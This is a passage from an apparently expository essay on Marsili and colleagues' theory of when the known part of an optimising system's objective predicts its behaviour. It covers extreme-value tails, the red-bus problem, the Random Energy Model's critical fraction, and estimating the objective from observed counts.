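Suppose there are only two states, and the known part of the objective is 0.2 larger for one than for the other. The state with the larger known part also has the larger total with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.2β)). The table lists β and this probability for three tail exponents. The numbers are calculated from the formulas above and do not appear in any of the papers.

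| Tail exponent γ | m = 10 | m = 100 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | β = 5.3, probability 0.74 | β = 16.7, probability 0.965 | β = 52.7, probability 0.99997 |
| 1 | β = 1, probability 0.55 | β = 1, probability 0.55 | β = 1, probability 0.55 |
| 1/2 | β = 0.072, probability 0.504 | β = 0.0072, probability 0.5004 | β = 0.0007, probability 0.50004 |

At γ = 2, a small advantage decides about three in four cases with ten unknown variables and practically all cases with a thousand. At γ = 1/2, the same advantage has almost no effect even with ten unknown variables, and its effect shrinks as more are added. At γ = 1, the number of unknown variables makes no difference. Marsili connects this case with efficient representations.

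Marsili notes that the Gumbel limit is asymptotic, but that the number of draws, 2^m, is very large even for moderate m. Ten unknown variables already give 1,024 draws. For m = 10 and γ = 2, integrating the exact distribution of the maximum gives 0.75, while the Gumbel limit gives 0.74.

A true Gaussian has a slightly different tail, and Pruszczyk and Schehr warn that the corrections to the limit are particularly large for it. For 1,024 standard Gaussian draws, the leading formula gives a typical maximum of 3.72, while the level that one draw in 1,024 exceeds is 3.10. This error hardly matters here because it is in the constant a, which cancels. The same kind of calculation gives 0.28 for the size of the noise, compared with a predicted 0.27.

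Two states are the easiest case for the model. At γ = 2 and m = 100, the best state has probability 0.965 if it leads one other state by 0.2. If it leads 1,023 equally good states by the same amount, its probability drops to about 0.03, because each of the others is unlikely but there are many of them. Whether the best state remains probable depends on how fast the number of other states grows compared with β.

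### Why more unknown variables can mean less noise

At γ = 2, each extra unknown variable makes the outcome easier to predict, because the system chooses the unknown variables too. With more of them, the best value of every state improves, and the best values of different states become more alike.

The size of the noise is roughly the average amount by which draws above the level a exceed it. Pruszczyk and Schehr use this average excess as their scaling constant. At γ = 2 the average excess over a level x is about 1/(2x). It shrinks as the level rises because the tail is thin, so a draw above a high level is usually only just above it. With ten unknown variables the level is 2.6 and the average excess is about 0.19, while with a thousand they are 26 and about 0.019.

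An exponential tail has an average excess of 1 at every level, just as a component that never ages has the same expected remaining life however long it has lasted. At γ = 1/2 the average excess grows with the level, from about 16 at a level of 48 to about 1,400 at a level of 480,000. The difference is like that between heights and fortunes. The tallest people in two cities of a million are likely to differ in height by only a few centimetres, while the fortunes of the richest may differ by billions.

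Pruszczyk and Schehr illustrate the thin-tailed case with a "pride of lions" that chases a lamb along a line. Each lion wanders at random, so its position at any moment has a Gaussian distribution. Only the lion in front matters to the lamb, and in a very large pride the front lion's position is almost perfectly predictable, even though the lions keep overtaking each other.

All of this assumes, as Marsili and colleagues do, that the spread of a single value of v stays fixed as m grows. But if every unknown variable adds its own effect, the spread should grow too. Suppose γ = 2 and the variance of v is proportional to m. The typical size of v then grows as the square root of m, which exactly cancels the growth of β. By this calculation, which is not in the papers, a state that wins with probability 0.74 at m = 10 still wins with probability 0.74 at m = 1,000. Physicists make the same choice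 in the Random Energy Model, where every state of N two-valued variables receives an independent Gaussian energy. In the version that Pruszczyk and Schehr describe, the variance of these energies is proportional to N, so that the energy per variable converges as N grows.

Smoothness makes the noise worse. If v is a sum of separate effects, as in the earlier example with 60 unknown variables, the best value varies between states with a standard deviation of 4.7. With 240 such variables, the standard deviation is 9.3, so more unknown variables mean more noise even though each value of v is Gaussian. The reassuring result in the table therefore depends on independent draws of fixed spread as well as a thin tail.

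### Tails that break the formula

The 2013 paper derives the Gibbs form for an unknown part with finite moments, meaning that the averages of v, v², v³ and so on are all finite. This condition is too weak because the largest of many independent draws can follow three different limiting laws, depending on the upper tail of v.

| Limiting law | Upper tail of v | Size of the noise as m grows | Two states with a fixed difference in u |
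|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | No upper limit, falls faster than any power of x | Grows, shrinks or stays constant, depending on γ | Gibbs probabilities |
| Fréchet | Falls as a power, x^(−α) | Doubles with every α extra variables | Approach 50:50 |
| Weibull | Has an upper limit | Shrinks exponentially in the simplest cases | The better state wins almost always |

Finite moments exclude the Fréchet law, but they don't exclude the Weibull law, because any bounded quantity has finite moments. Take v to be uniform between −1/2 and 1/2. With ten unknown variables, the best value at each s falls short of the upper limit by only about 1/1,024, so a state that leads by 0.2 practically never loses. The probabilities do not have the Gibbs form either. If one state leads by 0.001, the uniform case gives it a probability of 0.82, while a Gibbs distribution with the same noise size gives 0.74. (These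 figures, like those for power laws below, are not from the papers.)

This failure is mostly harmless for prediction, since a bounded unknown part makes the known part count for more. It may also be common, because a person's satisfaction and an organism's fitness presumably have upper limits, however high. The limit matters only if the best of 2^m draws gets near it. If v has γ = 2 but cannot exceed 10, the Gumbel formula is adequate for 50 unknown variables, because the best value is then typically about 6. It would typically reach 10 at around 144 variables, beyond which the limit determines the best value.

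Power laws are more damaging. If the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−3), the typical best value is about 10 with ten unknown variables and about 10 billion with a hundred, and the variation between states is of the same order of magnitude. A lead of 0.2 therefore gives the better state a probability of 0.51 with ten unknown variables and no detectable advantage with a hundred. The variance is still finite, and a histogram of moderate size may look unremarkable.

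When the unknown part splits into several groups of variables, Marsili finds that the group with the smallest tail exponent determines β, so a single heavy-tailed group can make β small. A hundred variables with γ = 2 produce noise of size 0.06, which would be tolerable, but ten more with γ = 1/2 produce noise of about 14 by themselves. A modeller who has checked nearly all of the omitted influences and found no heavy tails still can't rely on a large β.

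### Red buses and blue buses

The derivation assumes that the values of v at a given s are independent enough for their maximum to follow a Gumbel distribution, and that the maxima at different s are independent of each other.

The Gumbel limit can still hold when there is some dependence among the values at one s. Pruszczyk and Schehr consider a long series in which nearby values are correlated and distant ones are not. If we cut the series into blocks longer than the range of the correlation, the maxima of the blocks are nearly independent. The largest of them is the largest value overall, so the usual theory applies with fewer draws. For a stationary Gaussian series, the limit remains Gumbel as long as the correlation falls off faster than one over the logarithm of the distance.

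Such dependence can have only a small effect. Suppose the values of v come in blocks of 1,024 identical copies. A hundred unknown variables then behave like 90, which lowers β from 16.7 to 15.8 at γ = 2. But the configurations t are not points on a line, and in a smooth landscape each one may be strongly correlated with a large fraction of the others, so the argument does not cover the sum of separate effects.

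Dependence between the maxima at different s changes the probabilities. Under the Gibbs formula, the odds between two options are exp(β(u(s) − u(s′))), which do not depend on any third option. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In an example from Stata's *Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation*, people are twice as likely to take a car as to walk, and then a new bus service attracts a quarter of them. The odds of car against walking must stay at 2, so the shares become 50% for the car and 25% for walking.

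That could be about right, or the bus could draw almost all of its passengers from people who used to walk. In the standard counterexample, a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus with the same route, timetable and fare. Since all three options have the same u, the formula assigns 1/3 to each, so the share of people who drive falls from 1/2 to 1/3 even though the new bus differs from the old one only in colour. The share who drive should stay at 1/2, and each bus should get about 1/4.

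The formula wrongly assumes that the noise is independent across options. Whatever the analyst doesn't know about a commuter, such as a dislike of waiting or an office next to the bus stop, affects both buses equally. Their best values of v are therefore nearly the same, but the formula treats them as two separate chances to beat the car. The same problem arises with cities in the same region if a person's parents live there. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed Gaussian noise with correlations between the options.

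The problem could be serious for a theory with 2^n configurations of the known variables. Suppose the modeller adds a known variable that is irrelevant to the objective, like the colour of the bus, and applies only to some of the options. Each of those options becomes two configurations with the same u, which together get twice the weight. Doubling the weight would be correct if the best values were independent, because two configurations would give two chances of a high value, but it is wrong for a variable that changes nothing.

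The usual repair keeps the Gumbel distribution but groups similar options into "nests". Ransom, in *Lecture 5 GEV*, introduces it as one way around the red-bus problem, and *Multiple Choice*, a textbook chapter, gives the joint distribution behind it. For the options in one nest, the chance that η₁ ≤ x₁, η₂ ≤ x₂ and so on is

exp(−[exp(−x₁/τ) + exp(−x₂/τ) + …]^τ)

with τ between 0 and 1. At τ = 1 the noise terms are independent, and as τ approaches 0 they become identical. Each one is still Gumbel when taken alone. The resulting model, the nested logit, first gives the probability of each nest and then divides it among the options inside. For the three equally good ways to travel, the two buses together get

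2^τ / (1 + 2^τ)

This is 2/3 at τ = 1 (as in the ordinary formula), 0.59 at τ = 1/2, and 1/2 in the limit where the buses are indistinguishable.

Marsili's nested split of the objective can produce something similar. If some unknown variables affect every option in a nest in the same way, their contribution is a single draw for the whole nest, and only the remaining variables can separate one bus from the other. But to build the nests, a modeller must know which options share unknown influences, and the argument from ignorance that justified independent draws cannot provide that knowledge. Common sense is enough to group transport options, but someone would have to find out which internal states of a cell belong together.

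### Who sets the unknown variables

In the theory, the system chooses t as well as s. In many real situations something else determines t.

In the first example, a farmer sees the season's weather, t, and then decides which crop, s, to plant. The farmer can't influence the weather, so each crop has a single value v(t|s) rather than the best of 2^m values, and the farmer picks the crop with the largest u(s) + v(t|s). The number of unknown variables matters only through its effect on the distribution of v.

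The noise is now v itself, and nothing makes it tend towards a Gumbel distribution. If v is Gaussian, the result is the probit model. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* remarks that probit probabilities cannot be written in simple functions, which is one reason economists preferred the logit. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, observed that people can use, or misuse, the logit formula without reference to any theory of choice.

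For two states that differ by 0.2, with the same tails as before, the better state wins with probability 0.62 at γ = 2, 0.59 at γ = 1 and 0.60 at γ = 1/2, whatever the value of m (this calculation is also not from the papers). With thin tails, a system that can adjust its unknown variables is more predictable than one that cannot, with a probability of at least 0.74 in the earlier table against 0.62 here. With heavy tails it is much less predictable, because the search over t finds exceptional values that outweigh any difference in u.

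Most systems probably have both adjustable and given variables. A cell, for example, can adjust its metabolism but not the nutrients around it. In the thin-tailed case, the noise from the adjustable variables shrinks as their number grows, but the noise from the given ones does not, which limits how predictable the system can become. If the given variables contribute one draw with γ = 2 to each state, the probability in the example approaches 0.62 rather than 1 as the number of adjustable variables grows.

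It also matters when the farmer learns the weather. The model would be right if the farmer had to plant before knowing the weather and maximised the same average return that the modeller calculates, as in the earlier example of options A and B.

Now suppose that an opponent sets t after seeing s, as in chess, where s is a player's move and t the reply. An engineer who designs for the worst load is in much the same position. The system then has to look for

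max over s of [ u(s) + min over t of v(t|s) ]

and the outcome depends on the lower tail of v, about which the tail exponent γ gives no information. If v cannot fall below zero, as in the formula used so far, the worst of 1,024 exponential draws is on average about 0.001. Every state has nearly the same worst case, and the one with the higher u nearly always wins. If v can take very low values as easily as very high ones, the worst case differs a good deal from state to state.

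When the two tails of v have the same shape, as they do for a Gaussian, the minimum is the mirror image of the maximum, so the noise is −η/β instead of η/β. Carson, Sun and Sun (2024) study choices with this mirror-image noise in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components*, but they do not derive it from an opponent. They found it when they accidentally flipped a sign while generating random numbers for a simulation.

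With two options the flipped sign makes no difference, because the difference between two Gumbel draws has the same distribution either way. With three or more, the probabilities are no longer of the Gibbs form. For three options, writing E₁ for exp(−βu₁) and so on, the first wins with probability

p₁ = 1 − E₁/(E₁ + E₂) − E₁/(E₁ + E₃) + E₁/(E₁ + E₂ + E₃)

The two subtracted terms are the chances that option 1 loses to option 2 and that it loses to option 3. The last term adds back the chance that it loses to both, which the other two terms subtract twice.

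The odds between two options now depend on the third, even though the noise terms are independent. With β = 1, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0, the odds of option 1 against option 2 are 2.7 when there is no third option. Adding a copy of option 2 with its own independent noise raises them to 3.2. The independence of irrelevant alternatives therefore requires the Gumbel shape, with its long upper tail, as well as independent noise.

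Carson and colleagues show the size of the effect with five pairs of running shoes whose known utilities are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.5 and 2. Replacing the ordinary logit's Gumbel noise with its mirror image lowers the least attractive pair's market share from 7.6% to 3.2% and raises the most attractive pair's from 43.7% to 52.7%. Gumbel noise occasionally gives a weak option a very large boost, whereas mirror-image noise occasionally gives a strong option a very large penalty but rarely boosts a weak one much, so the option with the highest known utility wins more often. With more than two options and the same β, a system that guards against the worst case is therefore more predictable than one that chooses based on the best case.

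This difference allows a rough test of the assumption that people optimise over the unknown variables, since that assumption implies a long upper tail. Carson and colleagues fitted both kinds of noise to six datasets from econometrics textbooks and well-known papers. The mirror-image version fitted better in all six and beat Gaussian noise in five. This counts mildly against the assumption for choices like these. It is hardly evidence that shoppers face an opponent, because a single omitted attribute with a lopsided distribution, or a mistake in the formula for u, can skew the noise in the same direction. Carson and colleagues do not claim that their version is generally preferable.

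## When the known part predicts what the system does

Under the Gibbs formula, the model's prediction s₀ is always the most likely single outcome, but it can still be less likely than all the other configurations combined, as in the earlier example with 1,023 equally good alternatives. In most systems, a few alternatives have a u close to that of s₀, and the great majority have a much lower one. Whether s₀ is more likely than the rest combined therefore depends on how many configurations there are at each level of u, and physicists already had a model in which these are easy to count.

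### Counting states in the Random Energy Model

Bernard Derrida introduced the Random Energy Model in 1980 as a simplification of a spin glass, a magnetic alloy whose atoms push and pull on each other in random directions. He left out the individual interactions and gave each state of the system its own independent random energy. In *Derrida's random energy models*, Kistler (2014) presents the version with N two-valued variables, where each of the 2^N states has a Gaussian energy with mean 0 and variance N. Kistler looks for the highest energy, while physicists usually look for the lowest, but the results are the same because the Gaussian is symmetric.

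The expected number of states with an energy above λN is roughly

2^N · exp(−λ²N/2) = exp(N(log 2 − λ²/2))

The number of states grows exponentially with N, while the chance that a given state is this high shrinks exponentially. If λ is below √(2 log 2), which is about 1.18, the number of states grows faster than the chance shrinks, so exponentially many states are this high. If λ is above that value, there are almost certainly none. The highest energy is therefore close to 1.18N.

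The expected number of states at a level can be misleading if a few rare landscapes have very many and the rest have almost none. Kistler rules this out by dividing the variance of the count by the square of its mean. Because the energies are independent, this ratio is at most about exp(N(λ²/2 − log 2)), which is tiny for large N as long as λ is below 1.18. Nearly every random landscape then has almost exactly the expected number of states at each such level.

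Marsili and colleagues apply the model to the known part. They draw u(s) independently for each of the 2^n configurations from a Gaussian with variance σ², and every value of v from a Gaussian with variance 1, so σ is the relative strength of the known part. The modeller knows all 2^n values of u. For an unknown part with variance 1, the inverse temperature is β = √(2m log 2). (The earlier formula gave 2√(m log 2) at γ = 2 because a tail of exp(−x²) corresponds to a variance of 1/2.)

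A small example, not from the paper, shows how the competition works with 20 known variables and σ = 1. These variables have about a million configurations, and the highest u among them is nearly 5. The table gives the number of configurations above each level of u, then that number multiplied by the Gibbs weight exp(βu) at that level, first for 5 unknown variables (β = 2.6) and then for 80 (β = 10.5).

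| Level of u | Configurations above it | Count × weight, m = 5 | Count × weight, m = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 166,000 | 2.3 million | 6 × 10^9 |
| 2 | 23,900 | 4.6 million | 3 × 10^13 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 3.8 million | 7 × 10^16 |
| 4 | 33 | 1.2 million | 7 × 10^19 |

With 5 unknown variables, the product peaks between 2 and 3, where thousands of mediocre configurations together outweigh the few excellent ones. With 80, the product keeps growing up to the highest level, so the outcome is almost always one of the very best configurations. Physicists call the first regime disordered and the second frozen, because a physical system that cools into the second gets stuck in a few states.

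### The critical fraction

The general threshold follows from the same comparison. Near a level u, the logarithm of the number of configurations plus the logarithm of their weight is

n log 2 − u²/(2σ²) + βu

This is largest at u = βσ². But the highest u in the landscape is about σ√(2n log 2), and if βσ² exceeds that, the best configurations dominate. Inserting β = √(2m log 2) gives the condition σ²m > n. With f = n/N for the known fraction of all N variables, this means that σ must exceed

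σ_c = √(f/(1 − f))

or, for a given σ, that f must be below

f_c = σ²/(1 + σ²)

The critical fraction f_c is 0.2 for σ = 0.5, 0.5 for σ = 1 and 0.8 for σ = 2. The whole objective has variance 1 + σ², so f_c is the share of the variance that comes from the known part, though Marsili and colleagues don't mention this interpretation. Prediction works if the known variables' share of the variance is larger than their share of the total number of variables.

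The derivation relies on the Gumbel approximation for the best value of v, but a second model of Derrida's gives the same threshold without it. In this generalised model, as Kistler describes it, a state has two labels, each with 2^(N/2) possible values. Its energy is the sum of a Gaussian that depends only on the first label, with variance a₁N, and a Gaussian that depends on both, with variance a₂N. This sum is u(s) + v(t|s) with half of the variables known and σ² = a₁/a₂.

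If a₁ is larger than a₂, the highest total comes from picking the best value at the first level and then the best continuation from there. If a₁ is smaller, the states with the highest totals are not the best at the first level but make up for it with an exceptionally high value at the second. The boundary is at σ = 1, which agrees with f_c = 0.5. At the boundary, the first-level values of the states with the highest totals are still below the maximum by an amount of order √N.

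Freezing does not make the prediction certain. *Universality Classes for Extreme Value Statistics* (Bouchaud and Mézard, 1997) gives a formula for how the probability is divided among the top states of a frozen system. Applied here, the formula implies that two independent draws of the unknown part give the same outcome with average probability 1 − σ_c/σ. Two draws can't agree more often than the most likely outcome occurs, and that outcome is s₀, so the average probability of s₀ is at least as high.

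At σ = 2σ_c this guarantees a probability of 0.5. A calculation that is not in the papers, using the full distribution of the weights, gives 0.63. If σ = 1, the modeller knows a fifth of the variables in this case. To guarantee 0.9 in the same way, σ has to be ten times σ_c, so at σ = 1 the modeller can know at most about 1% of the variables.

Marsili and colleagues describe the probability's change from near 0 to near 1 as "rather sharp", with a width of order 1/√N in σ. This is right on the disordered side, but on the frozen side the probability given by their formula rises slowly. At f = 0.5 and σ = 2, twice the threshold, it is 0.68.

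### How badly the prediction fails

Below the threshold, the probability of a correct prediction is the Gibbs weight of s₀ divided by the sum of all the weights. In powers of 2, the weight of s₀ is 2^(2σ√(nm)) and the sum is 2^(n + σ²m). Their ratio simplifies to

p(s₀) ≈ 2^(−N(1 − f)(σ − σ_c)²)

The formula printed in the 2013 paper has e in place of 2, because it omits a factor of log 2 in the exponent.

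Suppose a modeller knows 80 of a system's 100 variables, and σ = 1. Then σ_c is 2 and 20 variables are unknown, so the modeller's prediction is right with probability 2^(−20), or about one in a million. (The printed formula would give about one in 500 million.) The prediction is almost always wrong, even though the modeller knows exactly how the known part depends on its variables. A blind guess would be far worse, at one in 10^24.

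The figure of one in a million is valid only within the Gibbs approximation. Bouchaud and Mézard note that the Gumbel distribution describes the maximum of many draws only near its typical value. In the disordered phase, the winning configuration wins because its value of v is far above the typical maximum, where a Gaussian tail is much thinner than the exponential tail of a Gumbel distribution. The approximation therefore overstates how often configurations competing with s₀ have such high values of v.

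Counting directly avoids the approximation, though neither this calculation nor its result is in the papers. In units of √(2 log 2), the best of 2^k standard Gaussian draws is about √k. The total U has variance 2 and there are 2^100 complete configurations, so the best total is about √200, or 14.1. The known part of s₀ is √80, or 8.9, so s₀ wins only if v reaches 5.2. The best of its 2^20 values of v is typically only √20, or 4.5. The chance that at least one of them reaches 5.2 is about 2^(20−27) = 2^(−7), or one in 130.

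Both figures include only the leading exponential, and at this size the neglected factors could change either one several-fold. The two methods give the same threshold and an exponentially small probability below it, but their estimates differ by a factor of thousands in this example, which in practice separates a model that is never right from one that is occasionally right.

Requiring all 80 variables to be right is also a very strict test. By the direct count, the known part at the actual outcome is about 79% of its maximum, so the system does fairly well by the modeller's index even when the prediction is wrong. But if the values of u are independent, this does not help predict any single variable, because a configuration with a high u typically agrees with s₀ on only about half of the variables, as a random guess would.

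Marsili constructs a smooth alternative, in which u depends only on how many variables differ from s₀ while the number of configurations at each level stays the same. In this case, a known part at 79% of the maximum corresponds to about 6 of the 80 variables differing from s₀. The model still predicts all 80 variables correctly only about once in 130 cases, but it typically gets 74 of them right. Although the theory counts this model as a failure, it could be good enough for someone who only wants to know roughly what a system will do.

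### Thin and heavy tails

For a general tail exponent γ, the number of configurations above a level u is exp(n log 2 − (u/Δ)^γ). The system's behavior depends on how the logarithm of this number falls as u rises.

If γ is above 1, it falls slowly at first and then ever more steeply. The outcome settles at the level where a further unit of u would cost exactly β in the logarithm of the number of configurations. As the number of unknown variables grows, so does β, and this level moves up until it reaches the top. The outcome freezes when

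r > Δ^(−γ/(γ−1))

where r is the number of unknown variables per known one. At γ = 2 this is r > 1/Δ², which is the critical fraction again in a different notation.

The transition is continuous. Below the critical ratio r_c, the entropy of the outcome is n(1 − r/r_c) bits. If γ = 2 and Δ = 1/2, then r_c = 4. With 100 known variables, the entropy is then 75 bits for 100 unknown variables, 25 bits for 300, and nearly zero for 400.

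If γ is below 1, the curve bends the other way. The first small increase in u eliminates most of the configurations, and further increases cost less and less. An intermediate level is then the worst compromise. The outcome is either spread over nearly all configurations, most of which have a u close to zero, or concentrated on the few best. It becomes disordered when

r > (γΔ)^(γ/(1−γ))

so here additional unknown variables destroy a prediction that worked before. They do it abruptly. With 100 known variables, the entropy jumps from a few bits to nearly 100.

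Bouchaud and Mézard had already found this difference in their generalisation of the Random Energy Model. They call the abrupt kind a first-order transition, the term in physics for changes like the melting of ice. In their formula, the probability that two draws agree is 1 − γ just inside the frozen phase and zero just outside it.

At γ = 1, the logarithm of the number of configurations falls linearly with slope 1/Δ, and β is 1 for any number of unknown variables. The threshold is Δ = 1 for every r. Marsili connects this property with efficient representations.

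The table gives the smallest relative strength Δ at which the outcome freezes. For γ below 1, the Gibbs approximation is again unreliable, because a heavy tail makes exceptional values of v more common than they would be under a Gumbel distribution. A direct count (not in the papers) gives a threshold of Δ = (1 + r)^(1/γ) − r^(1/γ), shown in brackets in the table. For γ of 1 or more, both methods give the same threshold.

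| Tail exponent γ | r = 1/4 | r = 1 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 (1.14) | 1.25 (1.38) | 1.77 (1.82) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (1.5) | 2 (3) | 8 (9) |

The correction is large when there are few unknown variables and becomes small as their number grows. At γ = 1/2 and r = 1/4, a known part of strength 1 should be enough to predict the outcome according to the published formula, but by the direct count the outcome is spread over almost all the possibilities.

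Readers of the original papers should follow the equations, because some of the surrounding text contradicts them. The introduction of Marsili's 2019 paper labels both regimes "γ > 1", and a later sentence describes β as growing with the environment for γ below 1, although it shrinks in his formula. The 2022 review also reverses the direction of the abrupt transition in one place.

All of this assumes that u and v have the same tail exponent. Marsili and Roudi show that if the exponents differ, the part with the heavier tail determines the outcome in a sufficiently large system, whatever Δ and r are. For example, if either part is Gaussian and the other is heavy-tailed, the heavy-tailed part determines the outcome. This makes the phase diagram look like a very special case, since there is no obvious reason why the known and unknown parts should have identical tails.

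But a system can approach this limit slowly as it grows. Suppose the exponent is 2 for the known part and 1.5 for the unknown part. By Marsili and Roudi's scaling formula, a hundredfold increase in the number of variables of both kinds then reduces the effective strength of the known part only to about 46% of its original value. The diagram may still be reasonably accurate for systems of moderate size with similar exponents.

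### Is it better to know fewer variables?

In the thin-tailed case, oddly, prediction works for a given σ only if the modeller knows a small enough fraction of the variables. Marsili and colleagues write in their abstract that models can be predictable only when the number of relevant variables is below a critical threshold. Taken literally, this sounds like advice to ignore some of what one knows.

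It would be bad advice, because σ changes when a modeller ignores a variable. Suppose the model predicts s₀ correctly and the modeller then drops one of the known variables. Each remaining configuration now stands for two old ones, and its known part is the average of their two values of u. The value at s₀, which was the old maximum, is averaged with a typical value near zero, giving about half the old maximum. Averages of two independent Gaussian values have a standard deviation smaller by a factor of √2, so the best average in the new landscape is about 0.71 of the old maximum. This best average almost certainly belongs to some other configuration, so the new model predicts the wrong outcome.

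This calculation is not in the papers, but it uses only their assumptions. Dropping a variable halves the known part's variance but lowers f by only 1/N. The loss is unusually large because the values are independent. In a smooth landscape, a modeller might drop an unimportant variable and lose little, but the theory gives no reason to think that dropping it would improve the prediction.

The result is better understood as a comparison between systems. If two systems have the same known part, the one that can adjust more unknown variables is easier to predict. This is the thin-tail effect from the previous section, and it depends on the spread of v's values being fixed.

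Suppose instead that every variable brings its own contribution, so that the variance of u is σ²n and the variance of v is m. Now σ is the strength per variable, and the relative strength of the whole known part is σ√(n/m). The earlier threshold for the relative strength was √(n/m). The condition for a frozen outcome is therefore

σ√(n/m) > √(n/m), or simply σ > 1

and the known fraction has dropped out. (This derivation is also not in the papers.) With a fixed spread, a known part of strength 0.9 predicts the outcome as long as the modeller knows less than 45% of the variables. With a growing spread, it never does. At strength 1.1 the limits are 55% and no limit at all.

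The usual scaling in physics doesn't show which version is right. Kistler's two-level model has variances proportional to N at both levels, but this multiplies u and v by the same factor and changes nothing. The answer depends on whether the scale of v grows with m separately from the scale of u. When half of the variables are known, m equals n and the two versions agree, so that case doesn't help us choose between them either.

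The same objection applies at other tail exponents. Bouchaud and Mézard choose the scale of the energies so that the extreme energy is proportional to the number of variables, which requires a scale that grows as N^(1−1/γ). If one does this for u with n and for v with m, the threshold becomes Δ = 1 for every γ above 1 and every r. All the dependence on r in the upper rows of the table therefore comes from keeping the scales fixed. (Below γ = 1, the same rule would require the scale to shrink as variables are added, which is hard to motivate.)

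Marsili notes that the limit of a large system exists only because he gives u and v the same distribution, and that with different distributions v would have to scale with m in a particular way. In the review, Marsili and Roudi let the scale of v vary, and the critical scale they derive grows as m^(1−1/γ), as does the scale in Bouchaud and Mézard's convention.

Which assumption is more realistic depends on what the unknown variables represent. A person's satisfaction probably has a limited range, and someone who cares about 200 things does not obviously have larger swings in satisfaction than someone who cares about 50, which favours a fixed spread. In a cell, each additional gene may have its own effect on growth, which favours a spread that increases with the number of unknown variables.

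Merely describing the unknown part in more detail should not count as increasing m. If the modeller records the colour of the office as well as the job, for instance, the model lists more configurations t but has no more independent values of v. The system gains nothing from the longer list, and its behaviour is as hard to predict as before.

Smoothness is an even greater problem for the claim. If v is a sum of separate effects, as in the earlier example with 60 unknown variables, its best value varies between configurations roughly like a single Gaussian draw, with a standard deviation of 0.6√m. There is then no threshold, and at any fixed strength the chance of predicting all the known variables correctly falls exponentially as the system grows.

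In the smooth case, with 500 known and 500 unknown variables and a strength of σ = 2 per variable, the chance is below one in a thousand, according to a rough calculation that is again not in the papers. For independent draws with the same variances, it is at least one half. The difference is much smaller for small systems. With 50 variables of each kind, a similar calculation puts the chance in the smooth case at roughly one in five.

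Even where the theory holds, it would be difficult to use the threshold to decide whether to trust a model, because the known fraction f depends on the total number of variables, including those that nobody has thought of. A modeller could at most ask how many unknown variables the system would need for the prediction to be reliable, and whether that number seems plausible.

### Wigner's remark about few conditions

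In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Eugene Wigner, who had modelled heavy nuclei with random matrices, said that physics is possible in such a complicated world because there are "phenomena which are independent of all but a manageably small set of conditions", though it takes a skilled experimenter to find them. Marsili and colleagues suggested in 2013 that the critical fraction offers a general argument for why such phenomena exist. In 2019, Marsili added that complex systems can typically be described with few variables when γ is above 1.

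In the model, a handful of known variables can be enough to predict what a system does, even when it has a thousand unmodelled variables and changing any one of them completely redraws the unknown part. This can happen without assuming that the unmodelled variables are weak, if the system optimises over all of them and their effects have thin tails and a fixed spread.

In Wigner's own example, however, the other variables have practically no effect. Two rocks dropped at the same moment from the same height land together regardless of the weather or who drops them, and nobody has to adjust either to get this result. In the model, the unknown variables matter a great deal at every configuration, and they drop out only because the system picks the best value for each. That might describe an organism or a firm, but it doesn't describe falling rocks, the kind of regularity Wigner wanted to explain.

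The experimenter's skill is also a competing explanation. If scientists seek out and publish the rare phenomena that depend on few conditions, textbooks will be full of them even if they are not typical. Supporting the stronger claim would require showing that, among optimising systems not selected for predictability, those with more adjustable variables are easier to predict.

Marsili also says in a footnote that Wigner regarded being able to describe a complex system with few variables as a "wonderful gift". But in the lecture, Wigner used that phrase for how well the language of mathematics suits the laws of physics. The theory does little to explain that, since a known part made of independent random values is about as far from a simple mathematical law as a function can be. With 20 known variables, writing it down takes a table of a million numbers.

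## Learning the known part from observed behaviour

So far the modeller has known u exactly and tried to predict what the system does. More often, the modeller observes what the system does and wants to work out u. Marsili and colleagues call this the inverse problem. The data are M observed outcomes, such as the home cities of M people or M versions of a protein from different species. As before, all the outcomes share the same u, but each has its own draw of the unknown part.

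### From counts to the objective

Let K(s) be the number of observations in which the system was in state s. The fraction K(s)/M estimates the probability of s, which by the Gibbs formula is proportional to exp(βu(s)). Taking logarithms gives

u(s) ≈ c + (1/β) log K(s)

where c is the same for every state. If 400 people in a sample live in one city, 200 in a second and 100 in a third, the first city's u exceeds the second's by as much as the second's exceeds the third's, namely by 0.69/β. The counts do not determine β. With the earlier values for ten unknown variables, this gap is 0.13 if γ = 2 and 9.6 if γ = 1/2. Large differences in u with a noisy unknown part produce the same counts as small differences with a quiet one.

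The estimate of log K(s) is rough for rare states. The error is about 0.1 for a state seen 100 times and about 1 for a state seen once. For a state that never appears, the modeller gets only an upper limit.

The formula also assumes that every state has the same number of completions t. Suppose two cities have the same u, but one has ten times as many homes, and v has an exponential tail. With ten times as many independent draws of v, the highest is typically larger by log 10, or 2.3, so the larger city attracts ten times as many people. The modeller will conclude that the larger city has a higher u, when it only has more homes to choose from.

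### Resolution and relevance

Two states with the same count get the same estimate of u. Marsili and colleagues therefore argue that what a sample reveals about u lies in the counts and not in the identity of the states. They compare two entropies:

H[s] = −Σ (K(s)/M) log(K(s)/M), summed over the states s

H[K] = −Σ (k·m_k/M) log(k·m_k/M), summed over the counts k

Here m_k is the number of states that appear exactly k times, so these states account for k·m_k observations. It is unrelated to m, the number of unknown variables. In their review, Marsili and Roudi call H[s] the resolution and H[K] the relevance.

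For example, a sample of eight observations might contain state A four times, B twice, and C and D once each. The shares of the four states are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the resolution is 1.75 bits. If we group the observations by how often their state appears, half belong to a state seen four times, a quarter to a state seen twice and a quarter to states seen once, so the relevance is 1.5 bits. The remaining 0.25 bits come from distinguishing C from D, which Marsili and Roudi treat as noise because the two states appear equally often.

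The four cities in the search for Mr X had the same proportions. Knowing only the population of his city saves 1.5 questions, rather than the 1.75 saved by knowing the city itself, because two of the cities are equally large.

The table gives both quantities for several samples of eight observations.

| Counts of the states that appear | Resolution (bits) | Relevance (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
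| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
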